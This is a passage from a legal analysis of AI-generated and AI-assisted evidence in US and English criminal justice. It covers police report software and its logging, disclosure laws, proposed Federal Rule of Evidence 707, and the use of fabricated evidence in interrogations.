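American lawmakers have concentrated on software that drafts police reports. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, gave the main argument for regulating it in his 2025 article on "generative suspicion". A police report is often the only official account of an incident, and it influences the decision to detain someone, motions to exclude evidence and plea bargaining. Ferguson worries that the model's guesses will replace what the officer observed. Developers may also instruct the software to replace some words with ones they consider more objective, so the record may not contain the words people used.

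Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, stopped accepting police narratives written with AI. Resch describes a September 2024 memo in which the chief deputy prosecutor, Daniel Clark, reported that AI software had already placed an officer at a scene he never attended. The office can enforce its policy only if officers admit to using the software or somebody can detect its use.

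The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. A police report or other law enforcement record written even partly by AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have reviewed it for accuracy. The law covers any generative AI, so it should apply to general chatbots such as Copilot. It does not require anyone to keep drafts or logs.

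California was the second state to require disclosure, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025. The law, now in force as California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663*, has four main requirements:

- The report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
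- The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- It must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage went into it.

The retained draft is the important innovation. A judge or defence lawyer can compare it with the final report to see which parts came from the software and which from the officer, as the digital rights group EFF explained when it welcomed the law.

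However, SB 524 defines artificial intelligence narrowly, covering systems that draft reports from camera footage or an officer's dictation. It appears not to cover an officer who pastes an interview transcript into a general chatbot, as in *Gibson*, and a witness statement may not be an "official report". The audit trail need not include the prompts. The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's own statement. This is fair to an officer who corrects the AI's mistake, but it may make it harder to confront him with a draft he initially accepted.

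Other states have moved slowly. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, groups California and Utah with Texas and Colorado as early adopters of AI rules that directly affect the police, and describes the Texas approach as one of transparency and due process. In Utah, a follow-up bill, SB 205, would have made each agency state which software safeguards it requires and which its staff can switch off, according to the Utah Legislature's bill text. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the state Senate passed the bill 28–0 in February 2026, but it died in March without passing the House.

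Louisiana regulates lawyers instead. Since August 2025, Act 250 has required them to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it. A lawyer who knew, or should have known, that an item was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without saying so. This is useful because lawyers can't excuse themselves by saying they never asked. But the duty is in the state's Code of Civil Procedure, so it is doubtful how far it binds criminal prosecutors. A lawyer could also satisfy it easily if the police supplied a false clip with a matching hash and a tidy custody log.

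### What Draft One keeps

The leading report-writing product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, without analysing the video, and uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in the bracketed gaps, edits the text, signs an acknowledgement and submits the report.

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported, based on public records and Axon's manuals, that the company's report-writing software, Draft One, saved neither the first draft nor any later version, so nobody could tell which words came from the software. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports they had written with Draft One. The sheriff's office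 in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure line that staff could search for.

Axon replied that Draft One mirrors the way police have always written reports. In a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, the company said that only the final, approved report has ever been saved and discoverable, and that officers remain responsible for every word. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version. The comparison is fair for the officer's own edits, but it is a poor argument for deleting the software's draft, because Draft One generates factual claims and a word processor doesn't.

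Axon has since changed its position, at least partly. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes a feature for keeping original drafts, which Axon developed in response to new legislation. The feature is off by default and available only in the United States. The table shows what the system now records.

| Item | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Who requested a draft, and from which recordings | Logged |
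| Incident type, charge level and whether there was an arrest | Logged |
| The fact that the officer typed or dictated extra details | Logged |
| The extra details themselves | Not stored |
| The original AI draft | Stored if the agency turns the feature on |
| The officer's edits to that draft | Not stored |
| The signed acknowledgement | Logged with its full wording |
| Deletion of a stored draft | Logged |

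The lack of a record of what officers type into the software is a serious gap. Suppose Reed uses Draft One for his own report on the robbery and types that the shopkeeper mentioned a scar. The software includes the scar in its draft, and the agency stores that draft as the AI's original text. A defence lawyer who compares it with the final report will find no difference. She could compare it with the camera's audio, notice that nobody mentions a scar and see from the log that Reed added something. But Reed could say that he had typed only the shop's address and that the software had invented the scar. Storing what he typed would show whether that was true.

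Agencies can also let officers generate a draft without footage, using only what they type or dictate. Other safeguards are optional or easy to satisfy. An agency can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, but moving words counts as a change. By default the software does not draft reports on felonies or arrests, but agencies can lift this restriction. If an officer avoids this restriction by relabelling the incident, the log records the change.

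### Declarations and police guidance in England

English courts have begun to deal with AI in witness evidence, mostly in cases about private people. In *R v FGD*, a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, the complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination. According to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*, this led to an examination of her phone and the discovery of AI coaching. The trial judge halted the case, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision and ordered a retrial, as So (2026) reported in late July in *UK trial halts over witness' AI use*.

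Witness coaching is dangerous partly because it happens in private and nobody else knows what the coach suggested. In explaining the reversal in *FGD*, the court observed that everything the AI "coach" gave the complainant "was fully recorded" and that the jury could see it. Her main evidence was also safe because police had recorded it soon after she reported the alleged rape. The Law Society Gazette reports that the judges thought the case unlikely to be isolated and suggested that police chiefs, the Crown Prosecution Service and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee consider how to regulate AI in criminal proceedings.

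Reed Smith reports that in *Godwin v Godwin*, a civil case from April 2026, two witnesses said they had written their own statements and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. They no longer had the original drafts, so the High Court could not tell what the software had changed, and it treated their evidence with caution. A criminal court could reasonably treat a police-written statement in the same way if the original draft had not been kept.

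PoliceAI, the new national centre, has so far given forces little guidance on keeping records. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, several forces had begun using commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed them, and the centre's head, Alex Murray, has told forces to pause some uses and stopped some rollouts. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 June 2026, promises a public register of the AI tools that police use, with their purposes and risks. It also lists safeguards for Copilot among the centre's first-year tasks.

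The register would show that a force uses Copilot, but not that an officer used it on the shopkeeper's statement. Chief officers will remain responsible for the tools, and forces will mostly run them themselves, so any prompt logs will presumably stay with the forces. The centre's work on AI-generated false evidence is listed under misuse by criminals. PoliceAI does not appear to have published any rule requiring forces to keep prompts. It is developing tools to prepare case files, and Police Professional reports that these are due for national use in 2027.

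Dolan and Hill propose amending the statement of truth, which a witness signs, so that she either confirms the statement is her own and not the product of AI, or discloses that AI helped. House of Lords committees recently adopted a similar disclosure rule for written evidence. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has consulted on a similar declaration for trial statements. It would cover any use of AI to alter, embellish, strengthen or rephrase a witness's evidence, with an exception for grammar checking and transcription. No equivalent change to witness statements in criminal cases appears to have followed.

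In the statement case, a declaration by the witness would not reveal that the officer had used a chatbot. The shopkeeper never saw the chatbot, so she could truthfully sign that she had not used one. The officer who wrote the statement should also have to sign a declaration, in which he states which software he used and what he gave it.

### Whether a duty to declare can catch a fabricator

The main objection to these labels and declarations is that only honest people will comply with them. An officer willing to invent evidence will also leave off the label. Labels could even help him, because once honest officers mark their AI-assisted reports, readers may assume that an unmarked report contains only an officer's own words.

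This objection is mostly right about detection, but declarations are still useful. They discourage careless use, which is probably far more common than fabrication. They also let a defence lawyer ask an officer directly, under oath, whether he used AI. If he did and denies it, a single surviving log can expose the lie, and he will find it harder to claim that he didn't know the rules.

It is better to have the software record every prompt and draft automatically than to rely on what the officer says, because he cannot avoid the record by keeping quiet. The record has to be out of his control so that he can't delete it, and the defence has to know that it exists. Draft One meets some of these conditions, since its log is automatic and records deletions. But the agency decides whether to keep the original drafts, and the log omits the most revealing text. The Policing Project at New York University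 has published a model law, which Resch describes, that would require police to tell both the prosecutor and the person under investigation when they have used AI in a case. That would help defence lawyers who don't know to ask.

Asking a chatbot afterwards how it reached an answer is no substitute for keeping a log. Police Professional notes that an AI system's explanation may be newly generated text rather than a record of what happened.

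A police force that wants to hide misconduct can still delete its own logs. Sending a hash of each AI conversation to an outside body would expose later changes without revealing victims' details, as an outside log could for camera footage. The force would give the conversation to the defence, whose expert could check it against the hash. This should not cost much, but redacting conversations from hundreds of ordinary cases would take time, so a rule limited to evidence that prosecutors rely on would be more practical.

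Even a perfect log may not reveal that an officer gave the software false information, a limit that seems to get too little attention. The officer in *Gibson* told Copilot exactly what effect the statement should have. A more careful officer would type the lie as if it were a fact: "The witness says he had a scar on his left cheek. Please write this up." The log would then show that the scar came from the officer and not from the software, which is useful, but nothing in it would look improper. Only a recording of the interview, or the shopkeeper herself, could show that she never said it.

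### Private accounts

An officer can avoid his employer's log by using a free chatbot on his own phone. For *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026) searched in November for American guidance on unapproved AI tools in policing and found no rule above the level of individual agencies. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a passage on malware.

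Existing agency rules vary. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI on its own devices, a rule that, read literally, does not cover personal phones. The Illinois State Police forbids its staff to enter criminal justice or personal information into any public AI system, on any device. The Illinois rule is better, but a ban does not create a record when someone breaks it.

The legal duties still apply when an officer uses his own phone. Reed knows what he typed, and *Kyles* makes prosecutors responsible for disclosing favourable evidence known to the police. But American courts have disagreed over how far that covers wrongdoing an officer keeps to himself. In practice, the prosecutor will have nothing to disclose unless Reed confesses or somebody searches the phone.

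The chatbot company may hold a copy for a while. American investigators can obtain it with a warrant, but a defendant may not be able to. The Stored Communications Act generally stops email and messaging companies from giving the contents of messages to private parties, including defendants, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. Reed could also delete the conversation, and the company might then erase its copy within weeks. A defence lawyer who suspects Reed used a private account should therefore quickly ask a judge to order both Reed and the company to preserve the records.

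*FGD* is a useful precedent for searching an officer's phone. In that case, a court allowed what the Court of Appeal called a "broad and intrusive" search of the phone of a woman who said she had been raped. It would be odd for an officer who wrote the key statement in a case to have more privacy than she did, at least where there is some evidence that he used AI. But the defence still needs that evidence to justify a search. Strict logging on work computers may also push dishonest officers to use AI on their own phones. Forces therefore need to make the approved tool convenient enough that honest officers have no reason to use anything else, so that private use is suspicious in itself.

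### The three cases under these duties

In the statement case, Utah's law would require Reed to label the statement if it counts as a law enforcement record, while California's probably would not apply. English law would require him to keep the prompts and reveal them to the prosecutor. He could ignore all of these rules. If he used a work account with full logging, his instructions would probably expose him unless he had presented the scar to the AI as a fact. If he used his own phone, the defence would have to rely on the interview recording or the shopkeeper's memory.

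The report-writing laws are little help in the recording case. SB 524 covers only written reports, and Utah's disclaimer rule seems meant for written records. The forger probably used a video model outside the police system, so the police would have no record of his prompts. But he needed a frame of genuine footage to start from, and the evidence system should record who opened or downloaded that video. The defence can ask for this log under Rule 16 or the 1996 Act, and *Brady* would require prosecutors to disclose it if it pointed to tampering. An entry showing that an officer with no role in the case had exported the footage the night before the clip appeared would be a strong lead.

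In the laboratory case, Rule 16 entitles the defence to the results of scientific tests, and lawyers can also ask for the underlying data. These would not include the analyst's prompts, which she would have every reason to keep off the laboratory's computers. The defence would do better to request records that she did not make, such as the instrument's run log and the store's record of when the swab left its sealed bag. If the swab never left the store, it was not tested. This approach depends on the laboratory having kept those records, and in the United States *Youngblood* gives the accused little remedy if it deleted them as a matter of routine.

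## Expert evidence rules and proposed Rule 707

When an analyst tells a jury that the DNA on a knife came from the suspect, the jurors cannot check her conclusion themselves. American judges therefore have to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable before the jury hears it, and this test is stricter than the one for a video that Officer Reed vouches for. A federal committee has drafted Rule 707, which would extend the stricter test to AI output offered without an expert.

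### How judges test an expert

For much of the twentieth century, most American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required a scientific technique to be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which told judges to examine the expert's method themselves. They can consider whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use and how widely the field accepts it. Some states, including Washington and New York, still use *Frye*.

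Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the federal test. The party offering the expert must show the judge that each of these is more likely than not:

- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

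The judiciary added the words "more likely than not" in December 2023 because, as Furman explains, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has since recommended writing the same standard into Rule 104(a), which covers a judge's preliminary rulings generally.

In principle, Rule 702 helps an innocent defendant, because the prosecution has to prove that its DNA result rests on sufficient data without the defendant having to prove anything first. But judges have often been lenient. A 2009 report by the National Academy of Sciences found that they rarely excluded or restricted prosecution experts.

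English judges ask whether expert evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a stricter test in statute, but the government changed the procedural rules instead. Judges now have a list of matters to consider, such as the quality of the data and the margin of error. A party that serves an expert report must also disclose anything it knows that might undermine the expert's reliability or credibility.

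### How AI output can avoid the test

If an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the opinion. The Committee thinks it unclear whether the rule applies when nobody with expertise testifies. For example, a police employee might put a suspect's photograph into facial recognition software and tell the jury which name came back, without knowing how the software works. The hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else said outside court, probably does not apply to this testimony, because software is not a person.

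Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives a blunter example from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. No American evidence rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, so that judges could use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

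The Committee preferred to treat the software like an expert. Capra explained in 2024 that if a human witness would have to pass the *Daubert* test, so should a machine that does the same job, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*.

### The two versions of Rule 707

The Committee published the first version of proposed Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. That version, which Law360 reproduced, applies the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" when a party offers it without an expert and it would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness. The draft exempts the output of basic scientific instruments. The Committee revised it in May 2026.

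| | Published August 2025 | Revised May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated" evidence | A "product of artificial intelligence" |
| Further condition | Would be expert testimony if a person gave it | The same |
| What the party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out in the rule |
| Expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence |
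| Notice to the other side | No express requirement | Reasonable notice |
| Exemption | Basic scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |
| Definition | None | A system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set |

Although the revised rule covers evidence offered "without an expert", it would ordinarily require an expert to satisfy the judge that the system is reliable. The party could then present the output at trial without calling the expert. The proposed note to the rule acknowledges that there would be nobody to cross-examine, and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right.

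In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the note, judges should usually exclude the output of software whose workings nobody can explain, but they could admit it if an expert described how the system was trained and showed that it seldom makes mistakes.

Other parts of the note would help a defendant who suspects fabrication. The note says judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its result. They should also ask whether someone independent of the developer has tested it in similar conditions, and whether the opposing party has had enough information to challenge it. The note adds that a certificate showing where the output came from is not enough, since a record can be authentic and still be wrong.

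The definition comes from a 2020 federal statute. It is a good fit for facial recognition and for software that estimates whose DNA is in a mixed sample, but a looser fit for tools that generate video. The Committee's separate draft on deepfakes has its own definition of generative AI.

### Comments on the draft and the decision to wait

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings in January 2026 and received more than 70 written comments. The Justice Department and the Public Defender made separate submissions.

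The Justice Department had opposed the draft from the start. Its representative, Shapiro, cast the only vote against it in May 2025, PYMNTS reported. The Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. But courts are not bound by the Department's reading of Rule 702, so a prosecutor in the next case could argue that it does not cover a lay witness who only pressed a button.

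The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, and the New York City Bar Association saw a need for Rule 707 and told the Committee that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage this practice by giving it a rule of its own. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this".

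Most commentators thought "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposed the draft, noted that it would literally cover a computer printout. Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. This seems better than the Committee's new wording, because a conclusion from ordinary software, such as the shortfalls Horizon reported, can be just as wrong as one from AI.

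Commentators also disagreed about the link to Rule 702. Thomas Allman, a former corporate lawyer, told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that the draft was premature and that machine output needed a separate standard, with a presumption against admission. Under a separate standard, courts would apply different tests to the same software's output depending on whether an expert presented it, which the Committee wanted to avoid.

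In May 2026 the Committee agreed that the revised version would need a new round of comments, but decided not to publish it yet. Judge Dever had suggested that specialists in AI and law examine the draft first, partly to find out whether courts needed a rule at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The specialists' symposium took place at the Committee's October meeting in Boston. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the symposium's purpose was to decide whether Rule 707 and the deepfake draft were necessary and workable. The Committee does not appear to have approved Rule 707 there. Law360 attributes the stalemate to worries about burdens on litigators, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. As of early December 2026, Rule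 707 has no legal force.

### *State v. Puloka*

Courts can already exclude unreliable AI evidence when they are told that AI was used to make it. Joshua Puloka was accused of shooting three people dead outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, and said he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video of part of the incident, which a video producer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program.

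The enhanced video had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The prosecution's video analyst said that the program had added and removed detail, so the result was not an accurate record of the scene. The producer had no forensic training and did not know what videos the program was trained on.

In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough refused to admit the enhanced video. Washington uses the *Frye* test, and the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted AI enhancement. He also thought the video would confuse the jury and lead to a time-consuming trial within a trial about how the program worked. His ruling did not affect the original footage.

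The decision seems right, since the case could have depended on small movements that the program had estimated. But the defence offered the video and was open about the software. If a police officer had sharpened the same footage and filed it as the phone's original, no one would have asked for a *Frye* hearing.

A New York judge took a similar approach to written AI output in *Matter of Weber*, an October 2024 dispute over a family trust. An expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, but could not remember his prompt or say which sources Copilot had used. The judge put a simple investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on it. The problem again came to light because the expert admitted using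 Copilot.

### Detectors must pass the same test

Suppose the accused in the robbery case hires an expert who runs the police clip through a detector and gets a score of 86% fake. Before the expert can tell the jury that score, Rule 702 requires the defence to show that the detector is reliable and that she applied it properly to the clip.

That would be difficult, because detectors perform poorly on realistic footage and their scores come with little explanation. A judge who followed *Daubert* carefully would probably exclude the score and would also have to stop the prosecution from telling the jury that the clip had passed the detector, which seems fair to both sides.

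An expert who examined the camera, the file structure and the logs would have a better chance of being admitted. She could explain each step, and the prosecution's expert could repeat it. The lack of a published error rate might still count against her, although judges admit experts whose methods rest largely on experience.

Under these rules together, Reed's word is enough to admit a false clip, but the accused must meet the higher standard before the jury can hear scientific evidence that it is false. He could not avoid this by running the detector himself, because the revised Rule 707 would ordinarily require an expert. A defendant without money for one would be worse off than he is now, at least in a court that currently takes a relaxed view.

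Rule 104(a) offers a partial way around the problem. A judge deciding a preliminary question is not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege, so she could consider a detector's score when deciding whether to order the police to produce the camera, even if the jury never hears about the score. It is less clear whether a score alone would satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c), and given the detectors' record it probably should not.

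### The right to question the analyst

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used sworn certificates from a state laboratory to prove that a powder was cocaine, without calling the analysts to testify. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the analysts were witnesses and that the defendant was entitled to question them. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that an analyst who had falsified a result might reconsider if she had to repeat it under oath in open court.

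The certificates came from the Hinton laboratory, where Dookhan worked at the time. She continued to testify after the ruling and falsely swore that she had a master's degree in chemistry. Her case and that of Zain, who testified in person for years, are strong evidence against relying on the oath alone.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) closed a way around the defendant's right to question witnesses. The analyst who had tested suspected drugs no longer worked for the laboratory, so the state called a colleague who had not taken part in the testing. He used her notes and report to give what the state called his independent opinion. The Supreme Court held that when an expert passes on an absent analyst's statements to support an opinion, and they support it only if they are true, the prosecution is using them as proof. The defendant then has a right to question the analyst if her statements count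 as testimony, which the Court left the Arizona courts to decide.

This ruling bears on the laboratory case. If the analyst who invented the DNA result resigned before trial, a colleague could open her data file, interpret it honestly and tell the jury that the DNA matches the suspect. The colleague's sincerity would make the fake more convincing, and cross-examination would not expose the fraud because the colleague would know nothing about it.

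Courts have not settled how far *Smith* prevents this. Furman reports that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's report without describing it to the jury, and most apparently say no. The Committee has put off changing Rule 703, which allows experts to rely on hearsay, because it expects the Supreme Court to resolve the question.

Several federal appeals courts have also held that a machine's raw output is not a statement by a witness, so a prosecutor could argue that the colleague relied only on the instrument's data. The best answer is that the data prove nothing about the knife unless someone truthfully says they came from the swab, and only the absent analyst can say that.

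The defence can also lose the right by not using it. Many states let prosecutors rely on an analyst's certificate unless the defendant objects in time, and the Supreme Court accepted the simpler versions of this system in *Melendez-Diaz*. English law is more permissive. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, an expert can base an opinion on a colleague's written statement about preparatory work if the other side has notice, although the judge may require the colleague to attend.

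### Reliability rules and hidden fakes

A judge can test an AI system's reliability only if she knows that someone used it. A fabricator hides its use, so the hearing that would have exposed the system's faults never takes place. He may even claim to have used a different, sound process. In the laboratory case, the analyst falsely says that she ran a standard DNA test, a method that would easily pass *Daubert*.

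Rule 707 would not help much even if a defendant suspected that the evidence was fabricated. The draft's literal text covers any product of AI, whether or not a party admits using it. But a video of a suspect raising a knife does not resemble expert testimony, because an ordinary eyewitness could describe the same thing. Stricter rules for acknowledged AI use may also make concealment slightly more attractive, because an officer could avoid a hearing by not disclosing that software sharpened a number plate.

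A serious reliability hearing makes an invented result much harder to sustain. Under Rule 702(b) and (d), the prosecution has to show that real data exist and that somebody applied the method to this sample. A defence lawyer can ask for the instrument's files, the control samples and the laboratory's own validation tests. If the analyst invented only her report, she has no data to produce. If she also generated a data file, it has to be consistent with the other data from the run.

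Demands like these have exposed hidden faults before. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to analyse mixed DNA samples. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the Committee, ordered the laboratory to let a defence expert examine the program's source code. He found an undisclosed function that could leave some of the DNA data out of the calculation.

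Nobody had forged anything in that case, but the same access could help expose a forger. The scandals suggest that raw data are more useful than a live witness. An intern exposed Woods by looking through old data, after cross-examination had failed to do so for fifteen years. But somebody has to read the files, and many defendants have no expert to do it.

Courts could make this easier by requiring laboratories to automatically hand over the complete run and the instrument's log whenever the prosecution intends to use a DNA result. That would help defendants whether a person or a model had invented the result, without anyone first having to define AI.

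### What the rules would do in the three cases

Expert evidence rules barely apply to the statement case. The shopkeeper's description of the robber is ordinary eyewitness evidence, so neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 covers it. If an expert claimed to recognise a chatbot's style, her testimony would have to satisfy Rule 702, and it probably would not if she had only half a page of police prose to analyse. Bellin's proposal might help, because it would treat the sentence about the scar as a statement by AI and therefore as hearsay, but the defence would first have to find out that Reed had used a chatbot.

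In the recording case, the court admits the generated clip through Reed's testimony without testing its reliability. *Puloka* would help the accused only if the police admitted altering the footage. He could call an expert on the camera and its logs, but only if he persuaded the judge that her methods were sound.

The rules are strongest against fabricated laboratory results. The prosecution has to call an expert and prove that her result rests on real data, and the accused has a right to question the analyst who says she tested the swab. The defense should request the data from the whole instrument run before the analyst testifies, because she may lie calmly on the stand but cannot easily explain why the sample is missing from the instrument's log. If a colleague testifies in her place, the defense should object under *Smith* at once, since the accused may lose the right to question her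 by waiting.

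## Fabrications used in interrogations, warrants and guilty pleas

The rules on authentication and expert evidence apply to items that a party offers at trial, but a fabricated item can cause harm earlier. Police can show it to a suspect to get a confession, or describe it to a judge to get a search warrant. The jury then sees only genuine items, such as the confession or drugs found in the search. A fabricated item in the file can also frighten a defendant into pleading guilty, in which case there is no trial.

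Suppose nobody in the recording case files the four generated seconds as evidence. Instead, a detective plays them to the suspect, who comes to believe that he must have raised the knife and confesses. The prosecutor later offers only the confession, so nobody has to authenticate the clip.

### Lying to suspects in the United States

The leading American decision on police lies is *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969). Oregon police questioning Martin Frazier about a killing falsely told him that his cousin had confessed, and Frazier then confessed. The Supreme Court treated the lie as relevant but held that it did not make an otherwise voluntary confession inadmissible. Judges decide whether a confession was voluntary by looking at all the circumstances, including the suspect's age, the length of the questioning and any threats or promises. The prosecution only has to show that the confession was more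 likely than not voluntary.

Lower courts have applied *Frazier* broadly. Logan (2025), in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*, lists decisions that allowed police to make false claims about fingerprints, DNA, eyewitnesses and surveillance video. The most widely used American interrogation manual permits outright lies about evidence. When the criminologist Richard Leo studied real interrogations in the 1990s, he found that police confronted suspects with false evidence in 30% of them.

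An officer who types a false laboratory report to show a suspect meets all four conditions for state fabrication. In much of the United States this breaks no rule, although a prosecutor who knowingly offered the same report at trial would violate the Constitution.

### *State v. Cayward*

Florida police suspected Paul Cayward, aged 19, of sexually assaulting and smothering his five-year-old niece, but thought they had too little evidence to charge him. They fabricated two reports identifying semen on the child's underwear as his, one on a state agency's stationery and one on a private testing company's. The local prosecutor's office knew about the plan. Cayward had repeatedly denied involvement, but he confessed after officers showed him the reports and an investigator told him that the state would seek the death penalty. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), the Florida District Court of Appeal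 upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the confession.

The court accepted that police may lie to suspects verbally, and admitted that it was hard to distinguish spoken lies from manufactured documents on purely legal grounds. It relied partly on suspects' likely reactions, reasoning that an official-looking report seems more reliable than a detective's word, and that suspects expect police to bluff but not to manufacture evidence. Both points apply at least as strongly to an AI-made video. A film of himself is harder for a suspect to explain away than a laboratory report, which he can attribute to mixed-up samples.

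The court also worried about what would happen to the documents afterwards. Police might file them, colleagues might copy them, and the officers who knew they were false might leave or die. Reporters could obtain them under public records law. A lawyer might offer one at trial, where Florida's rules could have admitted one of Cayward's two reports without a witness. In 2022 Virginia's attorney general reported that police in Virginia Beach had used forged certificates from the state forensic laboratory in at least five interrogations, and that in one case somebody had presented the forgery in court as evidence. An AI-generated clip saved on a police server could be mistaken for real evidence in the same way.

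The court's final concern was public trust. It feared that if it approved false reports, police might go on to fabricate warrants and judgments.

These reasons are weaker when the fake leaves no record. Suppose detectives clone the voice of a suspect's friend and let the suspect hear it say over the telephone that he did it. With no document to file or copy, the worry about later use disappears, and a prosecutor could call the fake just another spoken lie. But the argument about persuasion, which seems the stronger one, still applies.

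Logan found no reported case of police showing a suspect a deepfake, and none appears to have surfaced since. The lack of reports is weak evidence that police have not done this, because a suspect fooled by a deepfake would have no reason to report it.

### Later cases, laws on minors and the English position

*State v. Patton* (2003), in which a New Jersey appeal court followed *Cayward*, is the closest precedent for AI-made media. Police had made an audiotape of an officer pretending to be an eyewitness and included true details about the suspect to make it more convincing. The suspect confessed after hearing it. Prosecutors played the tape at his trial, although they told the jury that police had made it. The court reversed the conviction and banned fabricated physical evidence in interrogations outright.

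Most courts have ruled the other way. In a 1996 case about a false forensic report, Nevada's Supreme Court saw no real difference between claiming that a report exists and showing a fake one. The next year, a Virginia court upheld a murder confession that police had obtained with dummy fingerprint and hair reports. A Maryland court objected that a written lie does not always affect a suspect more than a spoken one. That is true, but it doesn't show that judges can reliably identify the cases in which the written lie had more effect.

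Kentucky's Supreme Court took a middle course in *Gray v. Commonwealth* (2016), which involved a fake DNA report. Kentucky judges presume that a confession obtained with a fabricated document is inadmissible unless the state can firmly establish that the document did not overwhelm the suspect and was not critical to his decision to confess. Texas's highest criminal court reached a stricter result in 2010, holding that a statute on illegally obtained evidence excluded Ronald Wilson's confession. According to the John T. Floyd Law Firm, a detective had used an old laboratory report as a template for a fake one that attributed two fingerprints on a gun's magazine to Wilson.

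State laws against police deception in interrogations mostly protect only minors. Illinois and Oregon passed the first of these laws in 2021, and several other states have followed. In Illinois and Oregon, judges presume that a minor's confession is involuntary if police used deception to get it. Prosecutors can rebut the presumption in Illinois by showing that the confession was more likely than not voluntary, while Oregon requires clear and convincing evidence. Bills to restrict police use of false evidence against suspects of all ages failed in Connecticut and New York.

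California has gone further in restricting one tactic, the "Perkins operation", in which an undercover officer or informant, often posing as a cellmate, draws a suspect into talking. Governor Newsom signed a law limiting these operations against young people (Mihalovich, 2026, *New California law restricts undercover police operations targeting youth*). The bill covered people under 26 (Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026, *California Restricts Undercover Police Operations Targeting Youth*). An age limit makes some sense because young people are more prone to false confession, but a 40-year-old has no better way of telling whether a video is genuine.

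*Broken Trust* (Eichen, 2024) points out that England, France, Germany and Japan prohibit or tightly restrict police deception of suspects. English law restricts it without a flat ban. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, if the defence challenges a confession, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that police did not obtain it by oppression or by anything likely to make it unreliable. The judge can also exclude it as unfair. In *R v Mason* (1987), police falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on glass from a petrol bomb. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, and an English court would probably be no more tolerant of a generated video.

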